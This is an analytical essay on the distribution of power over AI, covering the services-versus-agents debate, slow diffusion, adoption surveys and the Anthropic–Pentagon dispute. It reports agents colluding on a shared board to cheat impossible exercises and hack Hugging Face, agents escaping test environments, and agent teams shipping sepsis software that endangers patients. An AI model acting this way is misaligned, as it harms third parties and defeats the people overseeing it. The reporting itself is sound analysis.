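Ngo also expected competition to remove people from the process, because an agent can act at once while a tool that only advises must wait for someone to act on its advice. If a chief executive can no longer improve on the strategy one AI suggests or on how another carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. It may then connect its narrow systems into one that makes decisions by itself and tell that system to maximize shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it a more relevant threat than the others.

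Products have since moved in the direction Ngo expected. Companies deploy agents that work for hours and choose their own intermediate steps, and most users don't approve every action. But this doesn't refute Drexler, who counted agents with bounded tasks as services. The important question is whether developers must give their systems broad, lasting goals to compete. So far, people set most of the tasks, and the agent usually stops when the task is done.

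Combining services might also create an agent. Using many services on an unfamiliar problem takes a coordinator that understands the world well, makes long plans and decides what every other service does. If the coordinator has goals of its own, it uses the services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator from bounded services too. Their disagreement would then be about whether such a coordinator could perform as well as a unified one, which no experiment has settled.

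### Teams that leave safety to somebody else

Even if no agent in a group has dangerous goals, the group can produce a result that none of its members would have chosen alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, both had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

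Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 of them. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, which made the lowest possible average $1,445 per patient. That was over budget, so the agents had to choose between missing too many sepsis patients and overspending.

A team had a manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the software. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models did not always do worse in teams. On the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

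Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis software, notice that it endangered patients, and fix it when they did notice. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. On the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, so the explanation fits less well there. All the teams used Claude models, and another Claude model judged the behaviors from transcripts.

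Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to give one programmer responsibility for the safety of the whole system and permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write the safety requirements in advance. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of single agents.

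The result matters for the incremental-bargains view because a buyer who contracts separately for eight services may have nobody to hold responsible for how they work together. Patients can die even when every supplier fulfils its contract. Putting one agent in charge also helped in the earlier experiments with shared resources. Here that agent needed authority only over safety, so control was spread more widely than it would be under a single coordinator.

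### The Hugging Face break-in

In a much larger incident, by contrast, agents went far beyond their assigned jobs to help one another. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents separate hacking exercises meant to be done in isolation. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), one agent with an impossible exercise set up a message board on July 8, using a system the agents shared. More than 50 agents joined within hours, and about 1,200 eventually took part, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files.

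Most of the agents were trying to pass exercises that they could not complete honestly. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they expected the automatic grader to check how they had obtained them as well. To learn more about the grader, they attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. About 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI had not switched on the check they expected, so the first cheat would have worked.

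The agents on the board divided the work among themselves. One agent made about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and others passed its work on. The agents adopted signals for claiming a job or vetoing another agent's plan, though some conflicts still occurred. Recruiters asked agents with little computing budget left to risk failing their own exercises so that the group could learn something, and one recruiter ended its appeal with "please honor commit."

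A selfish agent whose run is about to end has nothing to gain from a good reputation, so the reputation threshold can't explain why many agents agreed. Some believed they had already failed and had little to lose. METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers." Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it, although agents recognized that it was unethical and outside their assigned tasks.

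The incident exposes a gap in the services argument. A group of agents can pursue something like a lasting goal even if none of its members has one. Each agent had a bounded task and a limited run, but the group's project continued when individual agents stopped. The agent that founded the board passed its research to a newcomer with a larger budget, and the newcomer became the main coordinator.

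However, the conditions were unusual. The exercises asked for hacking, and many agents faced a task they could pass only by cheating. Drexler's safeguards against collusion rely on diversity among systems, which was largely missing here. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary with the same title that the main participant was a single internal OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity.

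OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and agreed with METR on seven questions. It could also remove non-public information, though METR reported no unexplained removals that affected its main conclusions. The investigators could not query the main model and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a minor participant, to read the transcripts. Some readers of the *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong objected to calling it independent under these conditions. One also singled out an agent that had refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious.

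Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI said it would tighten its safeguards. Smaller incidents seem to be fairly common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that Anthropic's agents also escaped test environments to cheat, and that METR documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

### A few companies behind many services

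The number of agents is a poor measure of the number of independent parties. Most of the 700 attackers were probably copies of one model, made by one company. Thousands of ordinary business services also run on models from a few suppliers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest public ones. Two companies whose agents negotiate with each other may depend on the same supplier, which can change how both agents behave by updating one model.

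When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, it first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not tell a victim from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. The filters may well be sensible, since the same material could help criminals, but the suppliers had decided in advance what to block for every customer.

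The open-weight model also limits a supplier's power. Suppose 1,000 customers each get 10 units of value a year from the leading model and would get 8 from the best model they can run themselves. A supplier that threatens to cut them all off can demand at most 2 from each, or 2,000 in total. Without the alternative, it could demand up to 10,000. The amount at stake in bargaining with a supplier therefore depends on how far open models lag behind the leading one.

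Drexler's report allows for either outcome. He expected the ability to develop AI to be widely distributed, but also thought proprietary tools and large corporate resources would favor the leading organizations. If those organizations keep their best models to themselves, as they partly do now, the market for services may look competitive while the most important decisions stay with a few companies.

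### Who would make the commitment?

A party has a reason to join a commitment race only if it will still care about the outcome when its commitment takes effect. A translation service gains nothing by binding itself to a demand it might make in five years. If all advanced AI were like this, Kokotajlo's two AIs would never rewrite themselves to prepare for meeting each other. Any early, aggressive commitments would come from the people, companies or states using the services.

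However, a service without lasting goals also has no reputation to protect. In the earlier formula, its discount factor is zero, so the threshold for aggression is zero as well. If it aims only to get as much as possible from one negotiation, it has no reason of its own to hold back. The company that uses it has to restrain it, and will do so only if others hold the company responsible. If they rarely connect the company with its agents' aggressive acts, the company can profit from aggression even over small stakes. Clear liability for what agents do would make aggression less attractive.

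Services could also make it easier for their users to commit. A company can tell its agent to accept nothing below a certain price, give up the power to change that instruction, and let the other side inspect it. This serves the same purpose as Schelling's bet with a third party, probably at much lower cost. It can fail in the same way if the other company has already committed itself.

States can approve a plan in advance and have machines carry it out. Drexler pointed out that American nuclear strategy took decades of human planning but provides for a very fast counterstrike. He used this to show that people can keep control of strategy when events move quickly. The arrangement also makes a threat believable, because it leaves little time to back down.

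One critic of the model asked what would happen if the services advised every major power that whoever acted first was certain to dominate the world. Each government would then have a strong reason to act first, even if none of its AI systems had goals of its own. The critic also noted that a secret advance in computer hardware could upset a balance between sides with similar services.

The services model therefore reduces the incentive to commit early, and does so most where many small users can choose among several suppliers. It reduces that incentive much less for a state or a leading AI company, which already has lasting goals and may be competing for very large stakes. The effect also weakens as companies connect their services into permanent operations. An operation that runs for years with instructions to maximize profit has a reason to commit early, even if no single system in it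 would remember the commitments.

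## Gradual diffusion: technological history and adoption surveys

Companies can make AI services a permanent part of their operations only as fast as they can reorganize their work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this to take decades, even if AI improves quickly. They made the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. If they are right, control over AI may shift slowly enough for ordinary bargaining to keep up.

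### From invention to widespread use

"Normal" doesn't mean minor here, since Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet normal technologies. They separate four stages between a laboratory result and a changed economy:

| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | Computing costs, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
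| Innovation | Developers turn the methods into products | Developers must learn from real use, where errors are costly and much of the relevant knowledge is unwritten |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | People need time to change their habits and learn the risks |
| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | Firms, social norms and laws have to change |

The limits are tightest where mistakes do the most harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But that loop took more than two decades, because developers couldn't freely test bad software on public roads.

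A tool for predicting sepsis from the software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting what doctors already suspected.

Suppose a new method takes two years to develop, three to turn into a reliable product and 15 to spread through an industry. Doubling the speed of research only cuts the total from 20 years to 19. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor thought their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved. The argument is weaker if AI also speeds up the later stages. If it halved all three stages, the total would fall to 10 years.

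### What electrification can tell us

The essay's main historical example comes from the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the benefits of electricity didn't show up clearly in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years. Factory owners who switched to electricity gained little at first. The large gains came after they rearranged whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. They could learn to do this only by experimenting.

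Electricity is one example of a very useful technology that took decades to produce its main benefits, but one example can't show how long the next technology will take. AI reaches people through computers and phones they already own, whereas electricity needed new wires and motors. AI may well also help a company redesign itself, while factory owners had to work out better layouts without any help from electricity.

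Narayanan and Kapoor answered the first point by distinguishing between having a product available and using it. In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25% more productive.

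The 40-year delay was in productivity, not control, and this is the bigger problem for the incremental-bargains view. A factory that had scrapped its steam engine depended on its electricity supplier from that day on, even if national productivity had not yet risen.

### How many businesses and workers use AI

According to the latest Census Bureau figures, reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 25.0% of US business establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to use it within six months. Current use is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier.

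The Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses at a time from a sample of 1.2 million, and about 20,000 answered each round in late 2025. The survey first asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks in "producing goods or services". According to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, 3.7% of businesses said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025, the bureau replaced that phrase with "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to about 18%. The new wording therefore accounts for roughly half of the apparent rise from 10% to 25%.

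The Census Bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026. Because of an executive order, it asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" and noted that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The 25% figure probably includes answers to that version, and it isn't clear whether the new name affects them.

Other surveys give very different figures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared the Census data with surveys of individuals and of senior executives. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, reweighted the Census answers by each firm's number of employees. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page reports how often employees use AI in their jobs, based on web surveys of a randomly recruited panel. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed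 38,375 adults and asked the workers among them how much time AI saved.

| Measure | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Labor force employed at firms that use AI, according to executives (Allen) | November 2025 | 78% |
| Firms that use AI, weighted by employees (Bonney and colleagues) | Winter 2025–26 | 32% |
| Firms that use AI, unweighted (Bonney and colleagues) | Winter 2025–26 | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work (Allen) | November 2025 | 41% |
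| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup) | August 2026 | 53% |
| Employees who use it at least a few times a week (Gallup) | August 2026 | 32% |
| Employees who use it daily (Gallup) | August 2026 | 16% |
| Workers who say it saves them eight or more hours a week (Lazer and colleagues) | Summer 2026 | 9% |

Firm size explains part of the spread. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. If all of them and 17% of smaller firms used AI, about 18% of firms would use it, but those firms would employ about 64% of workers.

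However, weighting by employees raises the Census figure only from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. The rest of the gap probably has more to do with who answers and what they count as use. Allen suggested that businesses may take the Census question to mean substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to report using AI. Another measure is purchases, and more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

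Daily use is growing faster than occasional use. A year earlier, Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reported that 45% of employees used AI at least a few times a year and 10% used it daily, based on Gallup's survey of 23,068 workers. Since then, the share using it at least a few times a year has grown by about a sixth, while the share using it daily has grown by 60%, to 16%. If daily use kept growing at that rate, half of all employees would use AI every day in about two and a half years. Growth usually slows before then, but today's 16% doesn't by itself imply that reaching half will take decades.

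Companies still report small effects from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, about nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Similarly, 95.7% of businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their employment.

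So far, the most visible economic effect of AI comes from building it rather than using it. Lichtenberg cites Goldman Sachs estimates that US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP. That figure overstates the boost to GDP, because imported hardware doesn't count toward GDP. Goldman also found that data centers had added 319,000 construction jobs above trend since 2022, while companies had blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs since May 2023. The layoff figure leaves out jobs that companies never filled.

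### Access, use and dependence

An employee has access to AI if the employer provides it, uses it if it helps with some task, and depends on it if losing it would do real damage. Surveys measure access and use fairly well, but dependence is harder to measure. Time saved is probably the closest proxy for it in these surveys.

By that measure, dependence is concentrated. Lazer and colleagues found that 55% of workers don't use AI regularly, while the 9% who save at least eight hours a week account for more than half of all hours saved. Among firms that use AI, Bonney and colleagues found that 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. Gallup found that 65% of employees at organizations with AI see a benefit to their productivity, but only 14% strongly agree that AI has transformed how their organization works.

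Dependence matters most for control, because it determines what a supplier can demand. Suppose two companies each use AI for 1% of their working hours, one to polish emails and the other to schedule every delivery. They would look the same in a survey of hours, but if the supplier cut them off, the first would lose a little time and the second might have to stop shipping.

The cost of switching adds to the supplier's power. In the earlier example, the supplier could demand at most 2 units of value a year from each customer. If switching also costs the customer 5 units, the supplier can demand up to 7 in the first year. Power can therefore shift well before use becomes widespread. It can also stay the same while use grows quickly, if customers can easily change suppliers.

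### Who keeps control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organizations to keep control of AI, with oversight becoming a growing part of people's jobs. They prefer audits, live monitoring, automatic shutoffs and giving each system only the access its task requires. They would not have a person approve every action, because they think that person would end up rubber-stamping decisions or the company would lose to a less careful rival.

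They think market forces will do much to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind. Social media turned out differently because social harms are hard to trace to a particular company's algorithm. This fits the reputation threshold, which falls when counterparties are unlikely to find out who harmed them.

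*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis and adds that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. The Hugging Face break-in is a counterexample, because it began in an internal test and no customer had to adopt anything first. But the incident supports their advice on access, since the agents should never have been able to reach Hugging Face.

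### One chokepoint or many defenders

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is normal technology, governments should aim for resilience, preparing society to limit the damage from AI whoever has it. They reject nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and falling costs would force governments to keep tightening the restrictions.

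They also object that nonproliferation creates a single point of failure. If one barrier protects 1,000 hospitals and has a 10% chance of failing, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 are exposed. If each hospital instead has its own defense, and these fail independently 10% of the time, about 100 hospitals will be exposed, but almost never all of them. The average damage is the same, but the worst case is much less likely. This advantage disappears if every hospital buys the same security software, because one flaw could then expose them all. Worms exploited shared flaws in this way when they spread through Microsoft Windows computers in the 2000s.

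Resilience requires many decision makers. Software companies have to fix flaws, suppliers of synthetic DNA have to screen orders, and legislatures have to pay for defenses at schools and power companies that can't afford them. Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer several regulators to one. In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they admitted that this is hard to win support for in the United States, where so many bodies can block a decision that unilateral action by the president often looks like the only way to get anything done.

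The choice between resilience and nonproliferation affects whether control over advanced AI will be settled by many small bargains. Resilience spreads decisions among many parties, while nonproliferation lets a few governments and companies control access to the strongest models, which raises the stakes of each bargain among them. People who expect a decisive moment tend to favor nonproliferation, and could help bring about the concentration of power that makes such a moment possible.

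Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most, because rivals and open-weight models catch up. A few months could help a lot if defenders use them to repair software, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept this argument for milder measures, such as testing models before release. They also concede that promoting open models would make a superintelligent AI harder to contain if one appeared.

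### Fast uses in a slow economy

Slow adoption doesn't mean that power will shift slowly. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) largely accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy, noting that growth was average and that even radiologists' employment and wages were rising. But he pressed them on what would happen if they were wrong about AI's dangers.

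Kapoor and Narayanan replied that they had made two separate arguments. Their forecast for jobs relies on slow diffusion, while their view of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They agreed that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organizational adoption. For example, a criminal with a good hacking model doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator's approval.

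The original essay also excluded military AI, because much of it is classified and it has dynamics of its own. The companies that build AI are among its fastest adopters. These are the actors whose power matters most in a commitment race, and a survey of restaurants and law firms provides little evidence about them.

A single use of AI that is adopted quickly can be enough to cause a conflict. In the earlier worked example of shifting power, the rising side could keep the peace only if the declining side's chance of winning fell by a little under 6 percentage points per period. Suppose AI will eventually lower that chance by 40 points. If the decline is spread evenly over 20 years, it is 2 points a year and peace lasts. But if 10 of the 40 points come from a hacking tool that the rising side adopts within a year, and the other 30 still take 20 years, the first-year drop is 11.5 points, about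 twice what the rising side can make up for. The declining side would then have a reason to fight, even though three quarters of AI's effect on power was spreading as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

### Is AI still normal?

Some critics think electricity is the wrong comparison, because earlier technologies were tools for human thought and AI can replace that thought. They point to chess, where for a time a person working with a computer could beat the best computer playing alone, but eventually the person added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people add almost nothing to a chess program, but they attribute this to the computer's speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. AI's recent proofs of long-open mathematical conjectures are hard to explain by speed alone.

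They also made two predictions that could weaken their case if they proved wrong. They wrote that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Critics cite the rapid improvement in AI forecasts, as well as experiments in which models were more persuasive than people in debates. This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because the forecasting prediction included teams of trained people using simple software, and people can be persuaded in a debate without acting against their own interests.

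Thompson put more weight on recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. The first country to achieve this might gain a lasting advantage over all the others. He reported that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, puts the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position on self-improvement has shifted. In September 2025, they held that their thesis would survive it, because many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, where a better design can't remove them. For example, an AI that improves its own code still can't make a drug trial finish sooner. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

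Both statements can be true of jobs, since firms would take time to reorganize even around a superintelligent system. The new condition matters more for control, because Kokotajlo and others who worry about commitment races expect something like this discontinuity. A thesis that holds only without one can't do much to reassure them.

The normal technology view fits what has happened so far. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk published by the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), describes the usual pattern, in which a few enthusiasts show what a tool can do and most people wait until its usefulness is obvious. The surveys match this pattern, but they would also look much the same in the last year before a discontinuity.

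### Customers who haven't arrived yet

Slow diffusion gives the most support to the claim that future dealings stay valuable, because a supplier that has yet to win three quarters of its market has a lot to lose from a bad reputation. In the earlier reputation example, a company with 20 counterparties had a threshold of 90 for aggression. If the number of counterparties grows by 5% per period, the threshold rises to about 164.

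This restraint can disappear once the market is full. Suppose the company ends up with 50 customers, but they depend on it so heavily that each would withdraw only a fifth as much business after an abuse. The threshold is then 45, even though the company has more customers than before. Slow diffusion may therefore only postpone aggression.

Gradual diffusion also supports the other claims less than the adoption figures suggest. Hospitals, banks and shops will make many small decisions about AI over many years, so the stakes there are divided and power shifts slowly. But thousands of new customers don't increase the number of suppliers or reduce the stakes of controlling the strongest models.

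Ordinary users can bargain best before they become dependent on a supplier, while suppliers are still competing for them. At that stage they can insist on the right to move their data, or keep a second supplier. Suppliers also gain from committing early, because they can get an exclusive ten-year contract more cheaply from a customer who doesn't yet know how much the service will matter. A mistake by either side would usually cost money rather than start a war.

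Slow diffusion doesn't restrain a developer that expects self-improving AI within two years, because the developer places almost no value on customers who might arrive in 2040.

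## Five disputes over AI inside countries, 2025 to 2026

Five disputes in the United States give some direct evidence of how companies, officials, voters and authors already bargain over AI. Useful questions about each dispute are who bargained, what they stood to lose, whether anyone can undo the result, whether the parties must deal with each other again, and whether anyone made an aggressive commitment and benefited from it.

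### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of how the relationship between the Pentagon and Anthropic broke down.

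In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, which banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials call the company in real time whenever they needed an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, supported the Pentagon, arguing that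 a military can't plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

The dispute could have stayed small, because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier. But both sides committed themselves in public. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract. After that, a concession to Anthropic would have encouraged every other supplier to ask for the same, so the Pentagon was in the position of Schelling's union.

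On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military's other partners. Hegseth also raised the opposite possibility of declaring Claude essential to national security and forcing Anthropic to supply it without limits. Amodei answered publicly on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. Anthropic also had people watching its decision, since it had said that giving up these limits would betray its founding purpose.

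Neither side backed down. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He called the decision "final." But on March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

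The threat raised the stakes considerably. If the restrictions took full effect, Anthropic expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue, at least ten times the maximum value of the 2025 agreement. More than 100 business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it. A bargain over two contract clauses stays small only if neither side can link it to the rest of the other's business.

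A threat also works best when the target believes that giving in will make it safe. In court, the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect its own moral and policy judgments, whatever the contract said. Judge Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have escaped punishment just by accepting the Pentagon's terms. Other suppliers who share her interpretation have less reason to give in to a similar threat.

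### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite conclusions within a month:

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A statute on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
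| Ruling | August 27, 2026, by Judge Lin | September 25, 2026, by two judges to one |
| Was it retaliation? | Yes, for Anthropic's public criticism | No |
| Was there a security risk? | The government had no concrete reason to expect sabotage | The Pentagon had "ample support" for finding one |
| Result | Overturned this designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Left the other designation in force |

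The California ruling therefore did not restore Anthropic's position at the Pentagon. On September 3, Michael said the company was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026).

The judges disagreed partly about which models mattered. Judge Lin considered models already in use, which Anthropic can't alter or shut down after delivery. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it. The appeals court considered future models as well. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas expected the Pentagon to need a new model within three months, because AI would be "totally different" by then. Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*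 (2026), took seriously the possibility that "overly constrained AI models" would shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The faster models improve, the sooner a buyer must return to its supplier, and the supplier can bargain again each time. Fast progress can therefore make future dealings more valuable to a customer but less valuable to a developer that expects not to need anyone else.

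Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. At oral argument, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warns that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because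 it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Did the commitments pay?

So far, neither side has got what it demanded from the other. Anthropic kept its two limits but lost much of its military business, and it told Reuters that the designation had already cost it billions of dollars. Government lawyers replied in the California case that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that agencies hadn't yet ended its contracts. Judge Lin attributed this to her March order suspending the bans.

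The Pentagon may have been trying to pressure other suppliers. Judge Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Such an example lowers the reputation threshold if it frightens later counterparties into giving way. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, and trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. That fear might lead companies to accept the Pentagon's terms or to avoid defense work, and the court record doesn't show which is more common.

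In the Washington case, outside groups filed 15 briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired military officers and employees of OpenAI and Google. But filing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than turning down a government contract, so the briefs are weak evidence that others would join in resisting a powerful buyer.

The government also kept dealing with the company it had banned. A government can't easily keep a promise never to deal with a company again if it needs that company's next product. In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had started using it.

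### The White House accord

On September 29, four days after losing in Washington, Anthropic signed a safety accord with President Trump, who had written in February that the government "will not do business with them again!" Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, also signed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

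*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president presented the accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

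The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on some, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. By December 31, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

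The companies signed while members of Congress were preparing stricter rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
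|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

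A company can have good reason to sign a voluntary accord even if it cares nothing about safety. Suppose the outside audits it agrees to cost $10 million a year, and a law requiring approval before each release would cost it $500 million a year in delays. Signing pays if it lowers the chance of such a law by more than two percentage points. The government also gets some of what it wants in months instead of years. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, for example, would take 18 months to start.

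The accord carries no legal penalty, so it depends on reputation, which works only for failures that others can see. Anyone will notice if a company has no auditor on January 1, but it's much harder to notice that an auditor lacks access to important evidence, or to judge an audit when the company redacts the key evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's audit.

None of the seven parties seems to have made a strong commitment. They have many other matters to settle with each other, and any of them can abandon the accord later without losing much. But the accord is a poor example of control spreading among many actors, because six companies and one task force agreed on terms that could shape safety checks across the American industry, and the companies' customers had no say.

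### Local votes on data centers

AI companies also need permission to build the data centers that hold their chips. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) found that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

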